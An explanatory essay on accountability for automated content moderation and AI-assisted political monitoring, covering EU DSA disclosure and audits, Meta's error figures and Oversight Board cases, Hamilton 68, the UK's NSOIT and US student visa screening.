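If the nurse wins her appeal, she gets her post back, but she does not learn how many other people lost posts because the same model misclassified a metaphor as a threat. The person who restored her post may have no reason to ask. Answering that question requires someone to examine the system as a whole. In the EU, platforms must publish figures about their moderation, and the largest must also pay auditors to examine it. Meta also has the Oversight Board.

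### What European law makes platforms disclose

Under Article 15 of the DSA, all but small companies must report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, they must explain the tools' purpose, accuracy, possible error rate and safeguards. Article 24 also requires platforms to publish figures on disputes before independent bodies, including the share of decisions the platform carried out, but Appeals Centre Europe has trouble finding out this share.

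Article 42 sets stricter reporting requirements for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must report every six months and break down the accuracy of their automated tools by official EU language, so readers can compare German with Maltese, for example. Platforms can leave out Arabic because it is not an official EU language, no matter how many of their European users write in it.

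An error rate also depends on how the platform looks for errors. If it counts only successful complaints, it misses the wrongful removals that nobody contested. Rechecking a random sample would reveal those.

The public database of statements of reasons is limited because its records leave out the posts themselves. A researcher can use it to count how many posts a platform removed as threats in October, but not to check how many of them used threatening language figuratively.

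Auditors can examine the data behind such records. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give the auditor access to their data. The auditor's opinion on whether the platform met its duties is positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform pays for the audit, which creates a conflict of interest, but the law limits it. For example, the fee may not depend on the result, and the same auditor may not serve for more than ten years in a row.

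| | What it discloses | Who checks it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Totals, accuracy and error rates | Regulators and, at the largest platforms, the auditor | A fine for failing to report properly |
| Database of reasons | One record per restriction, filed by the platform | Anyone can search it, without seeing the posts | A fine for failing to file |
| Yearly audit | An opinion on each duty, with recommendations | The European Commission, and readers of the published version | The platform must act on the recommendations or justify its refusal; the Commission can investigate |

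The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. But a negative audit opinion by itself does not lead to a fine, because the Commission must first open a case and establish a breach.

Some duties are also too unclear for an auditor to settle. Suppose an auditor checks 200 rejected complaints and finds that a model rejected 60 of them without anyone reading them. The platform broke the law 60 times under HateAid's reading of Article 20(6), but it may have complied under Griffin and Stallman's reading if qualified staff supervised the model. The DSA also does not set a maximum error rate, though an auditor could object to a very high rate under the platform's general duty to enforce its rules diligently and proportionately.

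### One tenth of one per cent

In December 2025, Meta announced that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter, and estimated that about one in ten of its removals was wrong. The two figures are consistent because Meta removed less than 1 per cent of all content, and a tenth of that is less than 0.1 per cent.

The invented platform in the first row below has figures like these. It wrongly removes 100 million posts, a tiny share of what people post but a tenth of what it removes.

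| | Posts | Removals | Wrongful removals | Share of posts | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 billion | 1 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| People post twice as much | 200 billion | 1 billion | 100 million | 0.05% | 10% |
| The platform removes half as much | 100 billion | 500 million | 50 million | 0.05% | 10% |

In the second row, people have added 100 billion holiday photos that the platform took no action on. The headline error rate halves, although the platform makes as many mistakes as before. In the third row, 50 million people's posts do stay up, but so do 450 million posts that broke the rules. When Meta said it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 per cent, Social Media Today similarly pointed out that a platform that enforces less will inevitably make fewer mistakes.

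The share of all posts that are wrongly removed is still useful for estimating the average risk to users. At 0.1 per cent, someone who posts 1,000 times a year would lose about one post wrongly if everyone faced the same risk. But the risk is almost zero for a person who posts pictures of her dog and much higher for someone who writes angrily about ministers. Judging how well the system decides requires the share of removals that were wrong, preferably for political posts alone.

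Meta estimates this share by having people recheck samples of the posts it acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Two people may label the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes and that the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement. The labellers also apply Meta's own rules, so the measure cannot show whether a rule is too strict.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram by the end of June 2026. Instagram's precision had been just over 87 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, so its share of wrongful removals fell from nearly 13 to about 8 per cent. That is a considerable improvement if Meta measured both periods in the same way. It coincided with the spread of LLMs in Meta's moderation, but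 the averages do not separate LLMs' decisions from those of people or older systems.

A global average can also hide very low accuracy in one language. The EFF cites leaked Meta documents as showing that the company's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77 per cent of the Arabic posts the tools deleted were harmless, a precision of 23 per cent. The literal reading, that the tools deleted three quarters of all peaceful Arabic posts, is hard to believe. If 10 million of the billion removals in the example had a precision of 23 per cent, the platform's overall precision would fall by less than one percentage point. The documents are several years old, and the tools may have improved.

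Averages over time have the same defect. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period", but the rate of mistakes otherwise remained consistent. The summary gives no dates, countries or number of posts. Suppose a platform normally makes a million wrongful removals a day, and a bug doubles that number for the last three days before an election. The platform wrongly removes three million more posts, but the total for the quarter rises by only about 3 per cent.

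### What the Oversight Board can order

The Oversight Board can ask Meta about failures like this one. Its power to act on the answers depends on whether it is ruling on a case or recommending a change.

The Oversight Board's rulings on cases bind Meta. *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists in-depth reviews, shorter decisions for cases in which Meta has already reversed its decision, and rapid rulings in emergencies. If the Board orders Meta to restore a post, Meta must do so and must also consider whether it can treat identical posts the same way. Recommendations about rules and systems do not bind Meta, though it has to respond to them. The Board therefore has more power over single posts than over the thresholds that affect millions. The Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta's handling of the No Kings account in a public statement, which was not binding.

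Meta also pays for the Board. It pledged at least $30 million a year in 2024 and has since extended the funding through 2028 for an undisclosed amount, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The money goes into a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for an unwelcome ruling. But the Board needs Meta to renew the funding, so members who want it to survive have some reason to avoid a complete break with the company.

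The Board's dependence on Meta for information is probably the greater problem in its daily work, because outsiders can read a disputed post but only Meta knows how its systems handled it.

### A cartoon in the wrong bank

The Oversight Board can learn a great deal about a moderation error but sometimes can publish little of it. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows this in a case where one reviewer's mistake spread across a whole platform. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a parody of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta's systems removed it 16 months later, when it had been viewed three times and nobody had reported it.

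Meta's systems matched the cartoon without interpreting it. They convert each image in a bank into a string of data called a hash, then look for matching images in new posts or, as here, old ones. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Each later match was technically correct, because the posts did contain the banked image.

Several safeguards should have stopped this. Meta told the Board that two reviewers have to agree before an image enters a bank of this kind, yet it attributed the error to one reviewer. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different rule. Of the 215 other users who appealed, 210 won and five lost, although all had posted the same image. The successful appeals set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank when the Board raised the case a month later.

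Meta then restored the post, reversed the remaining removals and cancelled the penalties attached to them. It spent a long time verifying the number of removals but barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that the figure would give a false picture of the quality of the banks. The public therefore knows that 215 people appealed, but not how many times Meta removed the cartoon.

The Board recommended that Meta review a banked image after frequent successful appeals, limit how long the review takes, and publish error rates for the banks under each policy. Meta accepted the first recommendation in part in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023). Some teams already had an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of images after a few successful appeals, and Meta expected more teams to adopt it. It promised time standards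 for each bank instead of a universal limit.

Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that a bank is only one part of the system and that a later step may correct an earlier error. Appeals did correct the error for the 210 users who won them, but Meta corrected it for users who never appealed only after the Board intervened. The precision figures that Meta began to publish in 2025 partly meet the Board's request. But they cover whole platforms, so another cartoon wrongly placed in a bank would be as hard to detect in them as a short-lived bug.

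### 326 recommendations

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Board and committed to implement, or explore the feasibility of implementing, 80 per cent of them (about 260). This figure counts commitments, including some only to explore feasibility, after which Meta can still refuse.

For completed changes, one has to turn to the appendix of Meta's report on the Board for the second half of 2025, which tracks 89 entries:

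| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Complete | 21 |
| In progress | 49 |
| Long term | 17 |
| No further updates | 2 |

Meta considered just under a quarter of the tracked entries complete. Dividing 21 by 326 would be unfair to Meta, because the appendix covers only work tracked in those six months and some entries combine several recommendations.

The Board often specifies how it will judge whether Meta has carried out a recommendation, but Meta can also mark a recommendation complete without supplying the evidence the Board asked for. In one case, the Board wanted Meta to admit researchers and journalists who had used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for following public posts, to its replacement within three weeks. It asked for a full list of former users, with the waiting time for each, and for at least 75 per cent of them to be admitted on time. Meta built a new application portal, declined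 to share the list on privacy grounds and marked the recommendation complete. In another case, the Board wanted a survey in which at least 75 per cent of researchers found the replacement adequate for their work. Meta also marked that recommendation complete, citing user feedback and a public list of improvements, but no survey result.

These may be useful changes, and Meta openly labels them as implemented "in part". But Meta decides when to stop work on a recommendation. Anyone who reads only the status column will also overestimate how often the Board got what it asked for.

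After Meta suspended Donald Trump in 2021, the Board asked it to publish the number of restricted accounts by region and country. Meta now gives such figures in its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and considers the recommendation complete. Those reports cover only EU member states, so they do not show how many accounts Meta disabled in Brazil during the election there.

### The ruling on disabled accounts

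The Oversight Board mostly rules on individual posts, although it also reviewed Trump's suspension. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), issued on 4 June, was its first decision about a permanently disabled account. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to disable it.

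The Oversight Board was much more critical of how Meta reached its decision. Meta did not review either threat promptly, and the journalist had to complain to employees she happened to know. After they first raised the matter internally, Meta removed a post that called her a whore. It identified the two threats only after the employees raised the matter again. A precision figure counts that first removal as a success and leaves out the threats that stayed online.

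The account holder also had grounds for complaint. Meta had restricted his account ten times, but only by blocking him from broadcasting live, and most of his violations had nothing to do with live broadcasts. Instagram has no temporary suspension between this penalty and a permanent ban. The Board suggested a read-only period as a more suitable penalty. The published rules also contradicted each other, with one page announcing a 30-day restriction after five violations and another after ten.

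More than 750 people sent in usable comments, many of them about their own disabled accounts. Some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without human involvement. People who lost their accounts were the most likely to write, so the comments cannot show how common such experiences are. The Board nevertheless drew up principles for the whole industry. It said platforms should tell users what part automation played in a ban and let them explain in writing why the ban is wrong. Platforms should not rely on the same automated process to reach a different result on appeal. Human review should have priority in "edge cases", especially where someone can lose an account over a single violation. The EFF goes further and wants human moderators to decide appeals generally.

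Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, so Meta had nothing it was required to respond to. Engadget therefore reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that it was unclear whether Meta would change much. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, and it took up another such case in December. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) concerns an Instagram account that displayed Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name, but had posted nothing else. This time a person had reviewed the picture before Meta disabled the account, so the dispute is about how much a profile alone can prove.

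Meta referred both cases to the Board. At the time of the June ruling, the Board's charter did not allow it to hear appeals from users who had lost their accounts. As long as that remains so, Meta chooses which of its bans the Board examines, and it is unlikely to refer its most embarrassing mistakes first.

### The co-chairs on Meta's new AI systems

The Board's four co-chairs responded within days to Meta's March 2026 plan to rely more on advanced AI. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues expect benefits if the systems work as promised. They hope for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages that Meta has neglected. AI could also find violations at a scale that people cannot manage, and spare reviewers some of the most disturbing material.

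They also warn that such systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with a sudden crisis. They want Meta to audit the systems' actual performance regularly and publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. In their view, moderation needs independent oversight whether people or machines carry it out.

This last point is persuasive, given that people both added the cartoon to the bank and upheld its removal. The co-chairs offer the Board for the job, but the Board decides selected cases. These can show that a system is capable of a certain mistake, but not how often it occurs. To estimate that, the Board would need random samples of decisions, including posts that the system left up, and permission to publish its findings. The Board's test of how LLMs refuse political requests shows that it can run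 large experiments, but it ran that one on models that anybody can pay to use. It would need Meta's cooperation to test Meta's moderation in the same way.

### Do reports and audits change anything?

A sceptic could conclude that these mechanisms mainly produce documents, since platforms calculate their own error rates, pay their own auditors and, in Meta's case, decide when an Oversight Board recommendation is complete. More regulation has also not always led to more frequent reporting. In 2026, Meta switched from publishing its enforcement report every quarter to every six months, which it said was to match the timing of its DSA reports, though it still breaks the figures down by quarter.

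However, some recommendations changed the product. The Board asked Meta to let users explain in an appeal why they had posted something, such as to make a joke or to raise awareness of hate speech. According to the Oversight Board, Meta received more than seven million appeals in February 2024 against removals under its hate speech rules, and eight in ten of the users chose to give such context. Another recommendation led Meta to warn people before they publish something that may break a rule. In 12 weeks of 2023, over 100 million pieces of content triggered the warning. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, credits the Board's guidance with more specific notices for users whose content Meta removes after a formal government report. She reports that notification rates rose over a year by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram.

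These figures come from Meta and the Board, both of which benefit from showing that the arrangement works. They also measure how many people used a feature, not how many wrongful removals it prevented. A warning may lead people to delete legitimate criticism as well as insults. Still, the Board has done more than produce paperwork, since it changed the appeal form for millions of people.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for breaches that included an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. Both breached transparency duties, but the fine did not concern moderation error rates or a negative audit. The Commission also obtained binding commitments from Meta on complaints in November 2026.

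The appeal form allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches. The Board's recommendation gave users a set of reasons to choose from. In June 2026, the Board argued that people who lose an account should also be able to explain themselves in writing, but it could offer this only as a principle. By November, the Commission had secured a commitment, with a deadline, to a text box for complaints on Facebook and Instagram. It can enforce that commitment only for users in the EU, so a cartoonist in Colombia will get the same box only if Meta offers it there.

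## AI monitoring of political narratives

Unlike a cartoonist whose post disappears from Facebook, a person whose post ends up in a government analyst's report usually doesn't know that anything has happened to it, because the post stays online and nobody has to tell her. She may be one of several hundred people whose posts support the finding that "a coordinated network" opposes a policy.

### From a score to a stated fact

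The hypothetical ministry with the unpopular fuel tax would reach such a finding in seven stages. Its contractor first *collects* public posts that contain terms such as "fuel tax". This search misses a driver's post that says only "they're bleeding us dry at the pump", and picks up dozens of posts by a motoring journalist.

Software then groups the posts by claim. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts posts with similar numbers together. One group forms around the claim that the tax will close rural petrol stations. It may include posts from people who believe the claim, a comedian who mocks it and a fact-checker who quotes it to dispute it.

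*Labelling* is supposed to separate them. A model assigns each post a stance and may also mark its claim as true or false. But a claim about closures next year is a forecast, so nobody can yet show that it is false. Labelling it "misleading" may only mean that it contradicts the ministry's own forecast.

Another program infers which accounts are coordinating from matching text, shared links and mutual reposts. It scores each account from 0 to 1 and sends an alert when 400 accounts exceed the cut-off of 0.70. The analyst then writes a report. In response, the ministry might publish a rebuttal, a platform might remove the accounts, and a political campaign that bought the same report might tell journalists that its critics are fake.

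| Stage | What the evidence supports | What the next person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Two posts have a similarity of 0.82 | "Same claim" |
| Labelling | A post has an estimated 64% chance of being hostile to the tax | "Hostile" |
| Coordination | 400 accounts score above 0.70 | "400 coordinated accounts" |
| Report | The accounts posted similar text within an hour | "A coordinated network is driving opposition to the tax" |
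| Speech | The minister has read the summary | "Foreign bots are behind this" |

Applying the cut-off removes much of the information about uncertainty. Accounts that score 0.71 and 0.99 get the same label, and an analyst who sees only labels cannot tell them apart. The report and the speech then claim that the accounts are foreign and that they cause the opposition, although no score measured either.

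Errors in the early stages also carry into later ones. If grouping, labelling and the coordination check are each right for 90 per cent of posts, and their errors are independent, all three are right for only about 73 per cent of posts.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Coordinated accounts are rare, so even a good detector can flag mostly ordinary accounts. Suppose 1 per cent of a million accounts are coordinated, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them (its recall, or sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of the others (its specificity). It would flag 9,000 coordinated accounts and 49,500 ordinary ones.

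1. Of the 10,000 coordinated accounts, it flags 9,000.
2. Of the 990,000 ordinary accounts, it wrongly flags 5 per cent, or 49,500.
3. Of the 58,500 flagged accounts, 9,000 are coordinated, which is about 15 per cent.

The general formula is:

**Share of flags that are right = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)(1 − c))**

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of accounts that are coordinated), *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity. The result depends heavily on *b*, which the analyst usually does not know.

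| Coordinated accounts in a million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |

If 10,000 of the million accounts are coordinated, the detector classifies about 950,000 accounts correctly, so the vendor could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. An analyst could easily take this to mean that a flagged account has a 95 per cent chance of being coordinated. If the 400 accounts in the fuel-tax alert are typical of flagged accounts, only about 60 of them are coordinated.

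To correct this, the analyst would need to check a random sample of the flagged accounts. In a sample of 200, she would expect about 31 to be coordinated. For each account, she needs the posts, their exact times, the account's history and the reason the detector linked it to others. She should also run the detector on a campaign she knows is genuine, such as a trade union's, and see how many members it flags.

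A second test would help if it used a different kind of evidence. If it had the same sensitivity and specificity and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, both tests would flag 8,100 coordinated and 2,475 ordinary accounts, so 77 per cent of the accounts still flagged would be coordinated. But a second test that also compared wording would flag the same union members. The most useful independent evidence, such as shared devices or payments, is often available only to the platform.

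### Hamilton 68 and its 600 accounts

Analysts studying a network may argue that they don't need to classify every account correctly. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), a project of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, has defended its Hamilton 68 dashboard this way. From August 2017, the dashboard displayed the hashtags, topics and links that some 600 Twitter accounts were promoting. A Reuters report published by Fortune, *This New Website Aims to Track Russian-Backed Propaganda on Twitter* (2017), described them as accounts that analysts had identified as spreading Russian propaganda.

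In its original methodology, the Alliance for Securing Democracy explained that it drew the accounts from three networks: openly pro-Russian users, users who had joined disinformation campaigns linked to Russian state media, and apparent bots that amplified similar messages. Each network contained thousands of accounts. The team scored them by how closely they interacted with the network, using machine learning to approximate scores that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to calculate. It then reviewed the final list by hand and estimated that the list was at least 98 per cent accurate, so up to 12 accounts might not belong there. It kept the names secret, partly to avoid wrongly accusing even one account and partly because the users would have changed their behaviour.

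The 98 per cent referred to whether an account was relevant to the network, not whether Russia controlled it. The list deliberately included people who had absorbed Russian themes and might not know they were part of the network. It could therefore correctly include an American who sincerely and frequently shared articles from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, but a reader who thought the list consisted of Russian agents would wrongly take that person for one.

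Twitter reconstructed the list in late 2017 from the dashboard's requests for data. The journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about it in January 2023. According to his Racket News article, *Move Over, Jayson Blair*, the list had 644 accounts; 36 were registered in Russia, and 86 per cent were in English. Twitter staff found the accounts "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, who led the company's trust and safety work, thought that real people had been labelled Russian stooges "without evidence or recourse".

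Taibbi calls the dashboard a scam, but the emails can't prove that. According to a note in Twitter Files' *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (2023), a third party ran the searches and may have left material out. An account's place of registration is also a poor test of who runs it, because a covert operation has good reason to hide it. The staff's overall judgment is stronger evidence, since Twitter had account data that ASD lacked.

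In its *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) responds that it never presented the accounts as "Russian bots" and repeatedly corrected journalists who did. It also disputes the claim that #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about FBI surveillance, had no foreign involvement. Twitter later released data containing more than 5,000 uses of the hashtag by accounts it had linked to foreign operations. However, ASD itself judged at the time that Russian-linked accounts probably made up a very small percentage of the activity. The dashboard counted only tweets from its own list of accounts, so it could not show whether foreign accounts caused a campaign to spread or merely joined it.

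ASD's two descriptions of its human review are hard to reconcile. The original methodology describes a manual review of the final list, while the fact sheet states that the team did not individually review or verify all accounts. These can both be true if someone scanned the list for obvious mistakes, but a journalist who read about a manual review in 2017 could reasonably have expected a more thorough check.

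ASD denies sharing the list in any way that could have been used to silence or defame the people on it. News reports that attributed their hashtags to Russia probably did more damage to the causes they supported than to the people themselves. They began to find out that they were on the list only when Taibbi contacted them, about four years after ASD closed the dashboard in December 2018. The dashboard's successor, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Alliance for Securing Democracy Launches Hamilton 2.0 Dashboard*, tracked official Russian accounts and state media. This avoids having to infer who is behind an account, but it also means that the new dashboard cannot find covert operations.

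### Britain's monitoring unit

The British government runs its own monitoring through the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT) in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The team was called the Counter Disinformation Unit until October 2023. According to DSIT's privacy notice, *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), the team studies public posts, mostly in aggregate, with the help of a contractor, Crisp Thinking. If posts seem to break a platform's rules, it may send links to the platform, which decides what to do.

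DSIT says that it does not use people's data for automated decisions or profiling. It has said that the contractor's methods include keyword tracking and behavioural analytics, but has not published how far these rely on AI or how often they are wrong.

Much of what the public knows comes from Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that helped people ask the government for the data it held on them. The group's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) reports that "disinformation reports" contained lawful and accurate criticism of government policy by MPs, academics and journalists. A House of Commons committee heard the example of David Davis, a Conservative MP who had questioned Covid-19 modelling.

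The government defends the unit by saying it looks for trends rather than people. Paul Scully, then the responsible minister, told the committee that the unit did not monitor individual accounts and was not "some big, shady intelligence unit", according to UK Parliament's *Trusted voices*. He said he did not know of any MP from the two main parties whose posts had been removed because of it. An official added that the unit had spotted fake emails about Covid tests in schools, which allowed the government to rebut them quickly.

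Scully and Big Brother Watch could both be right, because an analyst who searches for posts about Covid modelling will find Davis's post without searching for Davis. To Davis, though, it hardly matters which search put his criticism in a report about disinformation.

The draft policy that Big Brother Watch obtained sets some real limits. Analysts may not repeatedly target one person, and ministers must approve sustained monitoring of a subject. NSOIT does not refer posts by journalists, political parties or elected politicians to platforms. Other citizens do not get this protection, although they are less able to defend themselves publicly.

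Big Brother Watch reported in June 2024 that referrals had fallen by 95 per cent since it published its first investigation. DSIT later disclosed 180 referrals for 2024, including ten in June, during the general election campaign. These numbers suggest restraint, but they do not show how many of the posts were false or how many the platforms removed.

### Screening foreign students in the United States

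Being flagged can have far more serious consequences for someone who needs a visa. In early 2025, the Trump administration began revoking the visas of foreign students who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests or criticised Israel. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) sued. Their complaint, as summarised by Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025), alleged that a programme called "Catch and Revoke" used AI to flag posts critical of Israel.

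The evidence at trial concerned people as well as software. Duke Law's *Identity of Speakers* describes a brief in which the plaintiffs said a "tiger team" at the Department of Homeland Security reviewed thousands of posts. According to the brief, the team worked with groups such as Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of critics of Israel, to flag more than 5,000 people. AI's role is less well documented. If a name came from an activist website, someone outside the government who had no obligation to be fair had already selected it.

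The government argued that immigration law barred any court review of the matter, and its lawyers denied that it had a policy of deporting people for their opinions. Financial Express' *Trump's US student visa crackdown faces court setback* describes the two powers in the Immigration and Nationality Act that the government relies on. One lets the Secretary of State start deportation proceedings if he personally decides that a noncitizen's speech conflicts with a compelling foreign policy interest, and the other gives him broad authority to revoke visas.

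On 30 September 2025, after a two-week trial, a federal court in Boston found that officials had pursued the policy to chill pro-Palestinian speech, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the plaintiffs. On 22 January 2026, Judge William Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave AAUP and MESA members a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status. Both sides appealed (AAUP, 2026). As of August 2026, the case was still before the appeals court, according to ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio*.

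A second judge, Noël Wise, ruled similarly on 28 August 2026 in a lawsuit by Stanford University's student newspaper. Wise held that using the two powers against students for their speech violated the First Amendment, and that the policies were so vague that they violated the Fifth. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, the newspaper presented evidence that student visa holders had refused to cover the conflict, asked for old articles to be removed or left the paper. Three days after the ruling, the government had not said whether it would appeal.

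These rulings concern what the government may punish, not whether it identified the right people, so the policy would have been unlawful even if software had classified every post correctly. For the same reason, the rulings would be of limited help to a student whose visa the government revoked because software misclassified a sarcastic post as support for terrorism. She would have to find out that software had classified the post and then show that the classification was wrong.

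### Why accountability is weakest here

Most people being monitored don't know about it, so they can't complain or ask for an explanation, as they could if a platform removed their post. DSIT meets its duty to inform them by publishing a general privacy notice. Users can learn from the notice that the monitoring team exists, but not whether their own posts are in its files.

Those who do find out then have to work out whom to question.

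| | Who monitored | Who supplied data or analysis | Who acted | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton 68 | ASD | Twitter, outside analysts | Journalists, politicians | A reporter who had the list |
| NSOIT | DSIT | Crisp Thinking | Platforms, other departments | Requests for their own data |
| US students | Homeland Security | Canary Mission, allegedly AI tools | State Department, immigration officers | Loss of a visa, arrest or the trial |

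If a platform wrongly removes a post after a referral from NSOIT, each participant can give a true but incomplete account of its role. Crisp Thinking can say that it only supplied analysis, DSIT that it only sent a link, and the platform that it applied its own rules. The user will see the platform's notice and appeal to the platform, which may never mention the government. DSIT chose the subject and sent the link, so it should answer for whether the referral was justified, even if the platform made the final decision.

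### Five possible checks

Parliamentary committees can question ministers in public. The Commons committee was concerned about the Counter Disinformation Unit's lack of transparency and asked for an independent review within 12 months, but it could not order one. In February 2024, the minister Jonathan Berry told the House of Lords that the team had never existed to "go after individuals" (Parallel Parliament, *Combating Disinformation*, 2024). He also said that ministers were the main people scrutinising it, and was reluctant to have it report regularly to Parliament (Global Government Forum, *UK minister defends government's rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit*).

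Later questions revealed little more. When an MP asked in 2025 for the team's statutory basis, the minister's reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025), named no statute. It said that DSIT ministers kept the team's work under review and remained accountable to Parliament. That accountability is weak if MPs cannot see the reports. National security is a fair reason to keep some of them from the public, but a committee with security clearance could read them in private.

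Data-protection law gives people a right to see data about themselves, which is how Big Brother Watch obtained its evidence. But NSOIT now keeps less personal data and typically deletes raw samples within three months. This protects privacy but makes it harder for people to prove that the team collected their posts. A log of searches and referrals that omits names would preserve some evidence and intrude less on privacy than keeping the raw samples.

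The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) looked into the Counter Disinformation Unit after a newspaper article in June 2023. Its letter to DSIT shows that it closed the case within two months, based on what the department had told it (ICO 2023). The ICO later confirmed that the case never became a full investigation (ICO 2024). The letter covers whether the unit had a privacy notice, a contract and a retention policy. These are proper questions for a data-protection regulator, but a unit can satisfy all of them and still call accurate criticism disinformation.

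**Freedom-of-information requests** can obtain documents that data requests cannot. In January 2025, someone asked DSIT for Crisp Thinking's reports from one week before the 2024 election. DSIT had already deleted all but one, and claimed that releasing any part of the last would harm national security. After a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), DSIT released a redacted version in October. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) upheld the redactions.

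DSIT's case for secrecy is partly convincing. If hostile states knew which keywords and patterns trigger an alert, they could change their wording. The case for hiding error rates is weaker. DSIT fears that disclosure would expose the limits of its tools, but publishing that, say, 40 of 100 sampled flags were wrong would not help anybody avoid being flagged. An official at the regulator read the full report, but only to decide whether it should stay secret, and nobody in that process had to check whether the people in the report belonged there.

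Courts can impose the strongest consequences, but they need a claimant. Big Brother Watch received legal advice that a challenge to NSOIT's policy had almost no chance without someone the team had demonstrably affected. The American cases met this requirement because students had lost visas and others could testify that they had stopped writing. The government's actions were severe enough to reveal the monitoring. A unit that only collects posts and occasionally sends a link is far less likely to face a trial.

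**Algorithm registers** are public lists of the automated tools that authorities use. The British register describes the Department for Education's drafting tool and the foreign ministry's triage tool, and gives the accuracy of some of the triage tool's labels. A similar record for a monitoring tool could list its purpose, its supplier, its error rate on ordinary accounts and what a person checks before a referral. However, national-security exemptions are likely to keep the most sensitive tools off the register, and people would not learn from an entry that a tool had flagged them.

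### The case for monitoring

Despite these weaknesses, governments still have reason to look for covert campaigns. Such campaigns depend on people not knowing who is speaking, and an ordinary user cannot see that 50 accounts or websites have the same operator. In February 2024, VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign digital interference, reported on a network it called Portal Kombat. At least 193 websites in the network presented themselves as news portals and spread pro-Russian content to audiences in several countries. They mostly republished material from Russian and pro-Russian sources, much of it automatically.

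VIGINUM had stronger evidence than matching text alone, because the sites also shared technical features such as hosting and design. Independent supporters of a cause don't normally run their websites from the same infrastructure. VIGINUM also published its report, so journalists and other researchers could check the sites. Exposing websites posed less risk to ordinary people than labelling personal accounts would have.

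The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 report, *Disinformation diplomacy*, called for a National Counter Disinformation Centre and named VIGINUM among the foreign examples. A single centre could make it clearer who is accountable for British monitoring. But it could also have more power and remain just as secretive, unless Parliament gives an outside body the right to inspect what it flags.

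Little published research seems to examine how much working analysts rely on these tools. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment covers a similar subject, but its participants were members of the public with seconds to decide, while an analyst may have hours or days. Hamilton 68 offers some anecdotal evidence about the people who receive the results. Twitter staff privately tried to steer reporters away from stories based on the dashboard, and one employee compared the effort to "shouting into a void". ASD, which disagreed with Twitter about much else, also complained that journalists and politicians left out its caveats.

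## Designing human review that catches errors

Officials who review draft letters, moderators who review scores and analysts who review alerts all have to notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that people often lack this ability. Laws and policies often assume that they have it.

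Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies assign to them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty tools, because an agency can point to its human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm.

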